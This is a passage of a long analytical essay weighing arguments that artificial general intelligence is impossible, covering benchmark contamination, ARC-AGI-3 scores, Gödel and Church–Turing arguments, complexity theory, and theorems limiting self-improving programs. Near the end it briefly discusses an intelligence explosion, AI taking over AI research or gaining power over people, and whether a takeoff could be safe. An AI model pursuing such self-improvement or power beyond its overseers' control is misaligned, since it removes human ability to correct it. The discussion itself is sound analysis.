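Their main example is SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. A model has to change a program so that it passes the project's own tests. The best systems solved nearly 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop reporting scores on this smaller set. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from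 several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which strongly suggests contamination.

Remembered solutions make models look better than they are, but many of the flaws were in tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse. OpenAI found flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 16%, so a score near 80% is close to the highest that a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the solutions could expect. The audit is a strong reason not to trust the score, but it doesn't show whether the score was too high or too low, or by how much.

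A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, is meant to be more resistant to contamination. Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models scored roughly 23% on it at its release, against more than 70% for comparable models on SWE-bench Verified, but they acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder. Scale AI, which built SWE-bench Pro, reported a more informative comparison within the benchmark. Two leading models scored about 23% on public code, but 18% and 15% on private code from commercial firms. Private code may be harder for other reasons too, but contamination would produce such a drop.

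Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in each question and found that some commercial models could guess the missing option. Even someone who knows the subject can hardly know which wrong answers the examiner made up. A review of 55 studies, which Landgrebe and Smith also cite, found no method that reliably detects contamination in all settings.

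Selective reporting can raise scores without contamination. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models, some companies privately tested many versions and published only the best. Researchers found that Meta had tested 27 versions privately before one release. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will be about two standard deviations too high on average.

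Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but are not evidence that it is impossible. They also accept that models still make measurable, though more modest, progress on tests that resist contamination. In a footnote they describe language models as very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output.

### Games nobody has seen before

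Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests developers cannot prepare for will provide evidence against AGI, because machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". A token is a word or part of a word. They presumably mean new kinds of situations, because the claim is false if taken literally. Most long sentences are new, and models handle new sentences constantly.

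Landgrebe and Smith say this failure is already obvious from a 2025 study by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, who gave models puzzles of increasing length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make dozens of correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with discs and pegs, but went wrong after a few moves in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve. Shojaee's team suggested that the web contains few examples of river-crossing puzzles that size. Critics later noticed that some of the largest river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, but the 11-move puzzle did. The result supports Landgrebe and Smith's claim, though it concerns models that are now well over a year old.

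*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a newer test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, comes close to the kind they ask for. The foundation builds tests on which people do well and AI does badly. One of its founders is François Chollet, the critic of the intelligence explosion whom Landgrebe and Smith discuss in their book. *ARC-AGI-3* consists of small, abstract games without instructions. A player has to work out by trial and error what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games use no language and require no outside knowledge beyond basic ideas, such as what an object is.

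People can solve all of the games, though any one person may not solve every one. For the previous test in the series, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each task and at least two solved it. To limit contamination, the foundation keeps some tasks hidden and uses only these for its record scores.

In March 2026 the best score by a leading AI system on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5%. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, which the ARC Prize team attributed to better reasoning, according to The Decoder. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% in another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

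The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same two changes. Some of the earlier low scores therefore reflected the harness's poor handling of memory as well as poor reasoning.

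Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers warn that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. But ARC Prize says the harness helps a model remember and doesn't tell it how to play. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University that used a harness containing its builders' own understanding of a known game. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, because the builders' understanding did not transfer.

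Astra worked out the rules of each game for itself and wrote them down in a compact notation, along with the positions of objects and its unfinished plans. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. With the better memory, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. But it was much more expensive than a person. The run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000, while human testers received roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they completed it.

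Landgrebe and Smith could reply that developers have had public sample games to practise on since March, so a hidden game may be new to a model without being a new kind of game. If so, practice on the public games still carried over to games the model had never seen, and the question was whether learning can carry over in this way. They can defend their prediction only if they specify how different a situation has to be before it counts as absent from training. Otherwise they could reclassify any situation a machine handles as one it had prepared for.

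### Problems nobody has solved

Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test than ordinary benchmarks, which use problems whose answers somebody already knows, because a proof that nobody has found cannot be in the training data. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. A company's own comparisons need some caution, however. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that five figures in OpenAI's announcement changed after publication, including a rival model's FrontierMath score, which fell from 87.8% to 78%.

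OpenAI also claims that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians have tried to prove since the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network of points and lines where no single line is the only link between two parts, some collection of closed loops covers every line exactly twice. If the proof is right, the model found a proof that it could not have learned directly from any text.

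It can be hard to tell whether a proof is new. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős left. In January 2026 Tony Feng and colleagues, working with Google DeepMind's Gemini, reported that they had attempted 700 problems the site listed as open and settled 13. For eight of these, the system had found a solution already in print that the site had missed. The other five solutions seemed to be new. Feng's team thought the 13 had stayed open because few people had looked at them, not because they were hard.

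Five out of 700 is a low rate, but Landgrebe and Smith's claim is universal, so even a few new proofs count against it if it covers proofs. They could reply, consistently with their book, that mathematics is a logic system with fixed rules and a clear test of success, and that they never denied machines could do well there. But that would mean originality alone doesn't separate people from machines, and that the difference must lie in the openness of the situations people deal with.

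### Long work in open settings

None of these tests measures how a machine copes with open-ended situations over a long time. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same result. ARC Prize notes that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Everyday computer tasks are a little closer to ordinary work. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* a score of 72.6% on one test of such tasks, OSWorld 2.0, at an estimated 40 minutes or so per task. These tasks are still far from a project that lasts months, in which colleagues change their minds, some instructions turn out to be wrong and nobody can say in advance what a good result would be.

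Social settings are even harder to turn into a benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith's 2024 examples are looking after young children in a playground and silencing a heckler with a witty reply. A tester can't repeat the same playground situation a thousand times, and a serious mistake could injure a child. Such abilities may therefore go unmeasured for a long time, whether or not machines have them.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that machines can never acquire practical intelligence, the mostly unconscious skill with which people handle the physical world, because nobody could ever provide the relevant training data. But a machine can sometimes generate such data by acting. In 2019 OpenAI trained a neural network to turn a Rubik's cube in a robot hand. The network practised entirely in simulation, without recordings of human fingers, while engineers kept varying the cube's size, the friction and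 other conditions. It then controlled a real hand, and could often carry on when experimenters put a rubber glove on the hand or tied two of its fingers together, though neither had happened in training. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the hand still succeeded in only about 20% of attempts at the hardest scrambles. Turning a cube is also a very small part of what people do with their hands.

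## Whether minds do things that no program can compute

The cube-turning hand failed most of its hardest tests, but that may only mean that engineers need a better program. Some critics of AI claim that minds do things no program could do, no matter how the program was obtained. This claim is stronger than the claim that nobody can obtain the right model.

Nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true. Yet a program that correctly prints "true" or "false" for it does exist. One program just prints "true", another just prints "false", and one of them is correct, though we don't know which. The halting problem is different because no program solves it, so nobody could find one even by luck.

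In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith made only the weaker claim that nobody can obtain a model of the brain. But in the same paper they write that "processes which cannot be mathematically modelled are not computable". This is true if "cannot" means that no adequate model exists, but it doesn't follow if "cannot" means only that nobody can find one, as Goldbach's conjecture shows.

### From clerks to physical systems

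In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines an effective method as one that consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives its result in finitely many steps, and can be followed by a person with only paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example. Turing was describing the work of clerks, called "computers", who did calculations for a living. Logicians accept the thesis largely because several very different attempts to define "effective" precisely all picked out the same functions.

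The thesis covers only work done by rote, so it doesn't imply that a program can do whatever a brain does. We also can't take that for granted, because most functions can't be computed by any program. Programs are finite texts, so we could put them all in a numbered list, but there are too many functions from whole numbers to whole numbers to list that way. An argument that brains are computable therefore needs a premise about physics.

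In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system, a class that includes anything people can experiment on. A Turing machine can't do this in classical physics, because quantities such as position vary continuously while the machine's inputs are strings of separate symbols. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could simulate every real system perfectly, given what physicists knew about the forces of nature. It would do some tasks faster than a Turing machine, but it would not compute any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine can't.

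Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument from this principle to a simulated brain in three steps.

1. The brain is a physical system of the kind the principle covers.
2. Physical laws govern how its state changes. In quantum mechanics, applying U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) to an isolated system's starting state gives its state after time t. H stands for the energies and interactions in the system, and ħ is a constant of nature.
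3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as precisely as anyone likes.

A real brain is not isolated, since blood, light and sound reach it, but the simulation could include a body and a room. An ordinary computer could run the same simulation in principle, but it would need an absurd amount of resources. In general, describing n particles with two states each takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The argument assumes unlimited resources, so it doesn't establish that people could build such a simulation.

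### Three objections to the simulated brain

Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. If it is false, a brain might do something uncomputable. Deutsch himself called it empirical. He saw nothing paradoxical in a physical theory that predicts a device able to solve the halting problem, and explained how an ordinary computer might detect a wrong answer from one. But the possibility that the principle is false is not evidence that AGI is impossible. Someone would have to find an uncomputable process in nature and show that thinking depends on it.

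A weaker principle would also be enough for AGI. In *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, Piccinini (2011) distinguishes the bold claim that a Turing machine can compute any physical process from more modest versions. He defends one of these, roughly that no device people could use for computing will compute anything a Turing machine cannot. An artificial mind also would not need to simulate a brain perfectly. Random molecular motion constantly disturbs every brain cell, so an ability that depended on the hundredth decimal place of some voltage would not survive.

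Their second objection, that nobody can obtain the equations and the starting state, concerns only what people can do in practice. Even if it is right, a program with the same abilities as a mind may exist.

Landgrebe and Smith also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, because it would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system. That is true, but the original brain doesn't predict its environment either, and they think it responds adequately all the same. A simulation that received sights and sounds as they occurred would respond as the brain would. The objection therefore counts against using a simulated brain to forecast the future, but not against the simulation being intelligent, in principle or in practice.

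### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that mathematicians can do something no program can. The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It rests on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

Suppose a program F prints theorems of arithmetic, deriving them from axioms by fixed rules, and can prove the result of any finite calculation. F is consistent if it never prints both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed how to write a statement of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F never prints G. If F did print G, a finite calculation could confirm it, so F could prove that it had printed G. This is equivalent to the denial of G, so F would print that too and be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore never prints G, which means that G is true. Lucas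 and Penrose use this result to argue that human minds can do things that no program can.

1. Suppose that some program F prints exactly the arithmetical statements that a certain mathematician could ever prove.
2. By Gödel's theorem, F never prints its own statement G, and G is true.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can prove something that F doesn't print, which contradicts the supposition.
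5. This works for any F, so no program matches the mathematician.

The standard objection to Lucas's argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To show that G is true, which F cannot do, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. F is by assumption a complete account of what the mathematician can prove, so it is probably a program too large for anyone to survey. Gödel's second theorem also shows that a consistent F of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If mathematicians are such programs, we should expect them to be unable to prove that they are consistent.

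Experience doesn't suggest that people can simply see whether a set of principles is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from principles he took to be laws of logic. In 1902, when his second volume was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to him, showing that those principles led to a contradiction.

Lucas replied that people retract a contradiction when they notice one, whereas an inconsistent logical system proves every statement. But a program can also retract statements, and one that does so is no longer the kind described in step 1, which prints theorems and never errs. Mathematicians feel sure that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and so accept the corresponding G. This shows that their abilities go beyond those axioms, but a program can add the same G to its axioms, so it doesn't show that their abilities go beyond every program.

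In 1994 Penrose offered a more elaborate version of the argument, which assumes that mathematicians know their own considered methods are sound. Chalmers answered in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mathematicians are programs. We should therefore reject the assumption.

Penrose's conclusion requires uncomputable physics, so he proposed that an undiscovered, uncomputable process linking quantum theory and gravity operates inside neurons. Such a process would refute Deutsch's principle, at least for computers that obey quantum theory as we know it. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the quantum states Penrose needs would break down in the brain within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too fast to affect the firing of a neuron. Defenders of the proposal dispute his assumptions, but nobody has found an uncomputable process in a brain or anywhere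 else.

### New uses for a screwdriver

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) base a more recent argument on affordances, a psychologist's term for the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a creature with goals. For example, a step lets a person climb, and a locked door prevents entry. People also find new affordances through everyday improvisation. Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a wax-soaked rag, push it into the hole and hold it there with duct tape.

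Roli and colleagues' main example is a screwdriver, which can tighten screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. They argue that nobody could list all its uses in advance, because they depend on people's goals and on what else is at hand, and both keep changing. We also can't deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block is heavy enough to make a good paperweight doesn't tell us that its corners can crack coconuts. But a program, they argue, works by deduction from a fixed ontology, meaning the objects, properties and relations that its makers gave it. They say it can recombine these but never find a really new use, and they conclude that no program can have general intelligence.

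Even if the list of uses is impossible to write, a program may not need it. Nobody could list all the melodies that people will ever write, but a short program can produce any of them in standard notation, given time. To find a use, a program needs a way to generate attempts and a way to tell whether one has worked. Roli and colleagues allow that a program could work out how to crack a coconut on an engine block if it had the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things and that coconuts are breakable. They say this wouldn't count as discovering anything new. But a person who cracks a coconut this way for the first time also knows about corners and shells, and we would still call it a new use.

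A program can even exploit a property that nobody told it about. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported using a program to evolve transistor circuits, much as Adrian Thompson had evolved his, but aiming for a steady oscillation. Instead of generating an oscillation, some of the winning circuits picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The program had found this new use for the tracks without any information about radio waves or aerials.

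The experimenters understood the strip as an aerial, and the program never did. Roli and colleagues could raise this as an objection, but they hold that even bacteria must be able to find new affordances to some extent, and bacteria don't understand anything in that sense either.

They also consider a robot that wants to open a coconut and has only an engine block. Moving at random, the robot might hit the block and register that the block is hard and sharp, but it would not know that this matters more than the block's being able to slide to the left. If the solution takes several steps and the early ones bring no visible progress, they write, success depends on blind luck "over some unknown time scale". Robot engineers know this difficulty well, but it concerns how long a search takes, so it makes success unlikely or slow, not impossible. Learning can also shorten the search. The robotics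 review *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) agrees that affordances depend on both the agent and its environment, and concludes that robots must learn to perceive them by building internal models that predict what their actions will do.

Psychologists have long tested creativity by asking people for unusual uses of everyday objects. In 2023, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave this test to 256 people and three chatbots, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers scored higher on average, though the best human answers matched or beat them. The chatbots may have read many of these uses somewhere, and naming a use is easier than carrying it out. Still, a program can evidently give good answers even though any list of uses must be incomplete.

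### "Some behaviour" and "every program"

Roli and colleagues compare their argument to Gödel's. They accept that we can always extend a formal model to cover a behaviour it has missed, but say the process never ends, so no model captures everything. They conclude from this that some behaviours of organisms are not computable.

The conclusion depends on switching the order of "every" and "some". It treats "for every program there is some behaviour it misses" as if it meant "there is some behaviour that every program misses". The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others. If we can always extend the model to cover the next behaviour, then some program covers that behaviour. Gödel's theorem has the same form, since each consistent F cannot prove its own G, but another program can print that G.

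Any creature's behaviour over a finite life is computable. If its senses can distinguish only finitely many situations, a finite table could list its response to every possible sequence of them up to its death. Nobody could build such a table, even for a mouse, so this doesn't help engineers. But anyone who says an organism does something uncomputable must be talking about an idealised creature with unlimited time, as Lucas and Penrose were.

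### Deciding what is relevant

Jaeger's later work concerns a step that comes before finding uses, which is picking out what is relevant. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) contrast small worlds, such as a game of chess, where every problem is well defined, with the large world organisms live in, where clues are scarce and ambiguous and almost anything might matter. An organism has to pick out what is relevant to a problem before it can reason about it, and they argue that no algorithm can fully capture how it does this.

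One of their reasons is that relevant things have no property in common, so no general definition could pick them out. But a program can learn to sort things without a definition. When a language model processes a sentence, its attention mechanism weights each earlier word according to the context. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Models now handle such sentences well, and nobody gave them a rule for what counts as relevant. This is a modest success by the standards of a large world, however, because somebody has already chosen the text.

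Their more interesting reason is a regress. To search for a solution, a program needs a limited set of possibilities. Choosing that set is another problem, which needs its own set of possibilities, and so on without end. If every choice of what to consider required a calculation, the program could never start. But it can start from a choice it did not calculate, such as a built-in preference for certain signals, and revise that choice when the results are poor.

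Jaeger and colleagues also explain the behaviour of bacteria this way. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison without working out that these are the things to attend to. Its ancestors acquired the habit by trial and error over many generations. Jaeger and colleagues call this "basic relevance realization". Computers can use trial and error too. If trial and error stops the regress for bacteria, the regress doesn't show that programs can't pick out what is relevant.

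The argument now depends on where goals come from. Jaeger and colleagues argue that things can be good or bad for an organism because it must constantly make and repair itself or die. They say a program pursues only targets that someone else set, and nothing matters to it. This may be a deep difference between living things and present computers, but it doesn't by itself limit what a program can do, since a chess program can win without caring about winning.

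Roli and colleagues raise a related objection to their own argument, that perhaps nobody could tell from the outside whether a system was a true agent or an algorithm mimicking one. They call this objection "quite serious", but answer that their account of agency explains more about organisms, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason for biologists to adopt the account, but an algorithm that no test could tell apart from an agent could do whatever the agent does. Roli and colleagues also grant that algorithms may achieve impressive and fairly general abilities, and that their argument might not apply at all to machines made from living cells.

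Jaeger and colleagues warn that being able to simulate a process on a computer does not make the process itself a computation. They are right, since a simulated storm does not make anyone wet. But Rapaport points out that when a process consists of handling information, a simulation of it can be the real thing. A simulated calculator gives real sums, and people could build a bridge from a simulated engineer's design.

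## Computational limits on learning and self-improvement

A program that could do everything a mind does might still need too much time or memory to run, or too much computation to find. Walsh (2016) bases one of his arguments against a Singularity on such limits in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*: "Even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity." Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that these requirements also matter to philosophy, including the debate over whether machines can think.

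### What a faster machine buys

A computer that carries out a trillion steps a second completes about 8.6 × 10¹⁶ steps in a day. The largest problem it can solve in that time depends on how the number of steps required grows with the problem's size, n.

| Steps needed | Largest n in a day | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 290 million | 9.3 billion | 290 billion |
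| 2ⁿ | 56 | 66 | 76 |
| n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 | 18 | 21 | 23 |

If solving a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine a thousand times faster can solve problems only about 10 units larger in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. If machine speed doubled every year, n would rise by one a year. Exponential progress in hardware therefore gives only linear progress on such a problem, and if the problem takes n! steps, progress slows as n grows.

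*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) responds to Walsh by citing Nick Bostrom's argument that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a person, and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. Such a speedup would make a huge difference to most kinds of work, but on the 2ⁿ task it raises n only from 56 to 76.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, accepts that no amount of intelligence will solve undecidable problems, such as the halting problem, but replies that a superintelligence doesn't need to solve them and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This seems right. In chess, for example, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that determining who can force a win from a given position on an n-by-n board takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Yet on the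 ordinary board, programs beat every human player without playing perfectly. Complexity limits people as well as machines, and an AI that takes over AI research only has to do better than the people who do it now.

Yampolskiy also suggests, too optimistically, that other kinds of computer, such as quantum computers, would avoid most of these limits. The best general quantum method for searching 2ⁿ possibilities, which Lov Grover published in 1996, takes about 2^(n/2) steps. That would double the n in the table if quantum steps were as fast as ordinary ones, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially.

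Complexity therefore sets a separate ceiling for each task. The ceiling is low for perfect chess on large boards. Applying Walsh's argument to a Singularity would require showing that AI research, or gaining power over people, depends on solving problems with similarly low ceilings.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Walsh adds the caveat that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest problem of a given size, whereas AI relies heavily on heuristics, methods that usually work well but come without a guarantee.

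An algorithm can take far longer in the worst case than it usually does in practice. Businesses plan production and transport with the simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n variables on which the method takes about 2ⁿ steps, or about a million billion steps for 50 variables. On the problems businesses actually have, the number of steps is usually only a few times the number of constraints.

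Finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns is another example. A method from 1962 needs only about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n towns. For 30 towns that is about 10¹² steps, whereas there are 4 × 10³⁰ possible routes to check. No improvement in hardware has ever given so large a speedup. In 2006 a team that included David Applegate and William Cook found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. Methods that accept a route a few percent longer than the shortest can handle many more points.

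Such successes bear on whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science. As Quanta Magazine (2023) explains, P is the class of problems that are easy to solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A filled-in sudoku is easy to check, but solving one seems to require trying many possibilities. If P equalled NP, some algorithm would make it trivial to solve enormous sudokus, break the best encryption and automate mathematical proof. Most experts think the classes differ, though nobody has proved it. Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that if they do differ, better solutions to certain problems would come only from more hardware, "not higher intelligence". But human thinking produced the 1962 method and, later, the far better ones behind the 85,900-point result.

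*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while codes remain unbreakable. This is because code designers choose keys at random so that nearly every case is hard, not just the worst one.

Walsh's last point is that heuristics have fundamental limits too. One such limit applies to long lists of conditions, each satisfied if at least one of three given statements is true. Deciding by coin toss which statements are true satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee noticeably more than seven eighths, even for lists whose conditions can all be satisfied. This limit on approximation again concerns what a method can guarantee for every list. Programs often satisfy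 all the conditions on the lists that engineers draw up when they check chip designs.

### The theorem about learning to be human-like

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) apply complexity theory to AGI. They claim to have proved that producing human-like AI by training it on human data is "intractable", which means that the computation required grows too fast with the size of the problem for anyone to solve it in general.

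Their formal problem, AI-by-Learning, features an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw examples from a distribution D. Each consists of a situation s and something a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given length K, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ the set of those that would be human-like in situation s, and n the size of the situation's description. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, though no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia's method may also fail most of the time, provided its chance of success shrinks no faster than that. Because these requirements are so modest, a proof that nobody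 can meet them would be very strong. Van Rooij and colleagues also allow almost any kind of program, as long as the options include something at least as expressive as simple neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines.

The proof is a reduction, which shows that a quick solution to one problem would also give a quick solution to another, Perfect-vs-Chance, that experts believe has none. In Perfect-vs-Chance, one is given examples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x every time, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to determine which. The proof relies on a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara that Perfect-vs-Chance is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

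1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a quick method for AI-by-Learning.
2. She feeds it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating x as the situation and y as the human-like behaviour.
3. She tests the resulting program on fresh examples. If a perfect short program exists, her method will find one that beats a coin toss, at least after enough attempts. If none exists, no short program it finds can do so.
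4. She therefore learns which case holds, and has quickly solved a problem that experts think nobody can solve quickly.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that creating human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable" and that any AI systems people build in the short run are "at best decoys".

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in step 2. Van Rooij and colleagues describe D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour doesn't have to work on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which may look nothing like human behaviour. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method learns every pattern a short program could produce. Computer scientists have known this kind of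 fact since the 1980s, and it doesn't show that human behaviour can't be learned efficiently.

He also shows that the proof would rule out things programs can already do. If we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label", every step still works, and the conclusion is that no one can feasibly train a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. But neural networks have done this well since 2012. The same substitution would also prove that a program can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

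Van Rooij had made a similar point herself in earlier work on human minds. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* reports her argument that a theory of human thought shouldn't be rejected just because it assumes people solve a problem that is hard in general, since the cases people meet may have a structure that makes them easier. For example, finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns is almost trivial when they all lie on a circle.

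Two points in her team's paper could support a defence. The team emphasises that D is not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this still allows any amount of behaviour that no person would produce. The team also says that, with pen and paper, people can in principle compute anything computable. Someone could argue from this that human behaviour includes patterns as hard as any in Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy considers this argument but doubts that people run arbitrary algorithms in their heads. When they use pen and paper, the training data can include the intermediate steps, which may make the pattern much easier to learn. Nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but an AI doesn't need to do that to be human-like, since other people can't do it either.

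A sound proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design that suits natural images. Perhaps no design suits human behaviour as well, but nobody has proved this. In 2025 Hirahara and Nanashima characterised the sequences that an efficient program can learn to predict, in terms of how well those sequences can be compressed as they arrive. If the same is true of human behaviour, whether a program can learn it depends on facts about people that no general theorem provides.

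Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) uses the case to illustrate how stating a sceptical argument precisely can expose its flaws. The theorem rules out a single efficient method that learns everything, but it doesn't limit what a program can learn from human data. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is learnable.

### What a self-improving program can know about itself

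An intelligence explosion requires AI systems to find improvements to AI systems. Several theorems limit how well a program can judge such changes in advance.

Henry Gordon Rice published the most general of these limits in 1953. It applies to any property that concerns what a program does, rather than how its text is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program answers every question in some exam correctly, and let G be a program that does. For any program P and any input, we can write a program Q that first runs P on that input and, if P stops, answers the exam as G would. Q passes the exam if P stops, and never answers anything if P runs forever. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so it cannot exist.

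By Rice's theorem, therefore, no AI can have a test that correctly determines whether any possible successor would be better. But the theorem doesn't limit how much an AI can improve, and an AI doesn't need such a test because it can consider only successors it is able to judge. In 2009 a team in Australia announced a proof that the seL4 kernel, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. They could prove this because they had designed the kernel with the proof in mind. An AI could also test its successor on many new tasks.

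Löb's theorem concerns trust. Imagine an AI that makes a change only after proving in some formal system F that the change is safe, and that wants to hand over to a successor with the same policy. It can't foresee all the changes its successor will make. It would like to reason that if the successor proves in F that a change is safe, the change is safe. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that for any statement S,

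if F proves "if F proves S, then S", then F proves S.

The formal system F can prove that a statement S is true if F proves it only when F already proves S. If F could prove this for every statement, it would also prove falsehoods such as 0 = 1. So an AI that reasons in F cannot prove in F that its successor's proofs are trustworthy in general, unless the successor reasons in a weaker system. After many generations, that system might be very weak.

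Everitt and colleagues report that a theory by Scott Garrabrant and others avoids such obstacles. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, so an AI can be highly confident in its future reasoning without a proof. Löb's theorem rules out one kind of certainty that a takeoff would be safe, but a takeoff could happen without that certainty, since AI companies don't wait for proofs before they train the next model.

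A third limit uses Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose that a program P₀ rewrites itself again and again without any input from outside. Anyone who has P₀ can recover version t by running P₀ and waiting for t rewrites, so

K(Pₜ) ≤ K(P₀) + K(t) + c

where c is a small constant. The number t takes only about log₂ t bits to write down. After a billion rewrites the program has therefore gained at most a few dozen bits of complexity. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, cites related results by Leonid Levin and concludes that a fixed computation "cannot manufacture information about an external mechanism from nothing".

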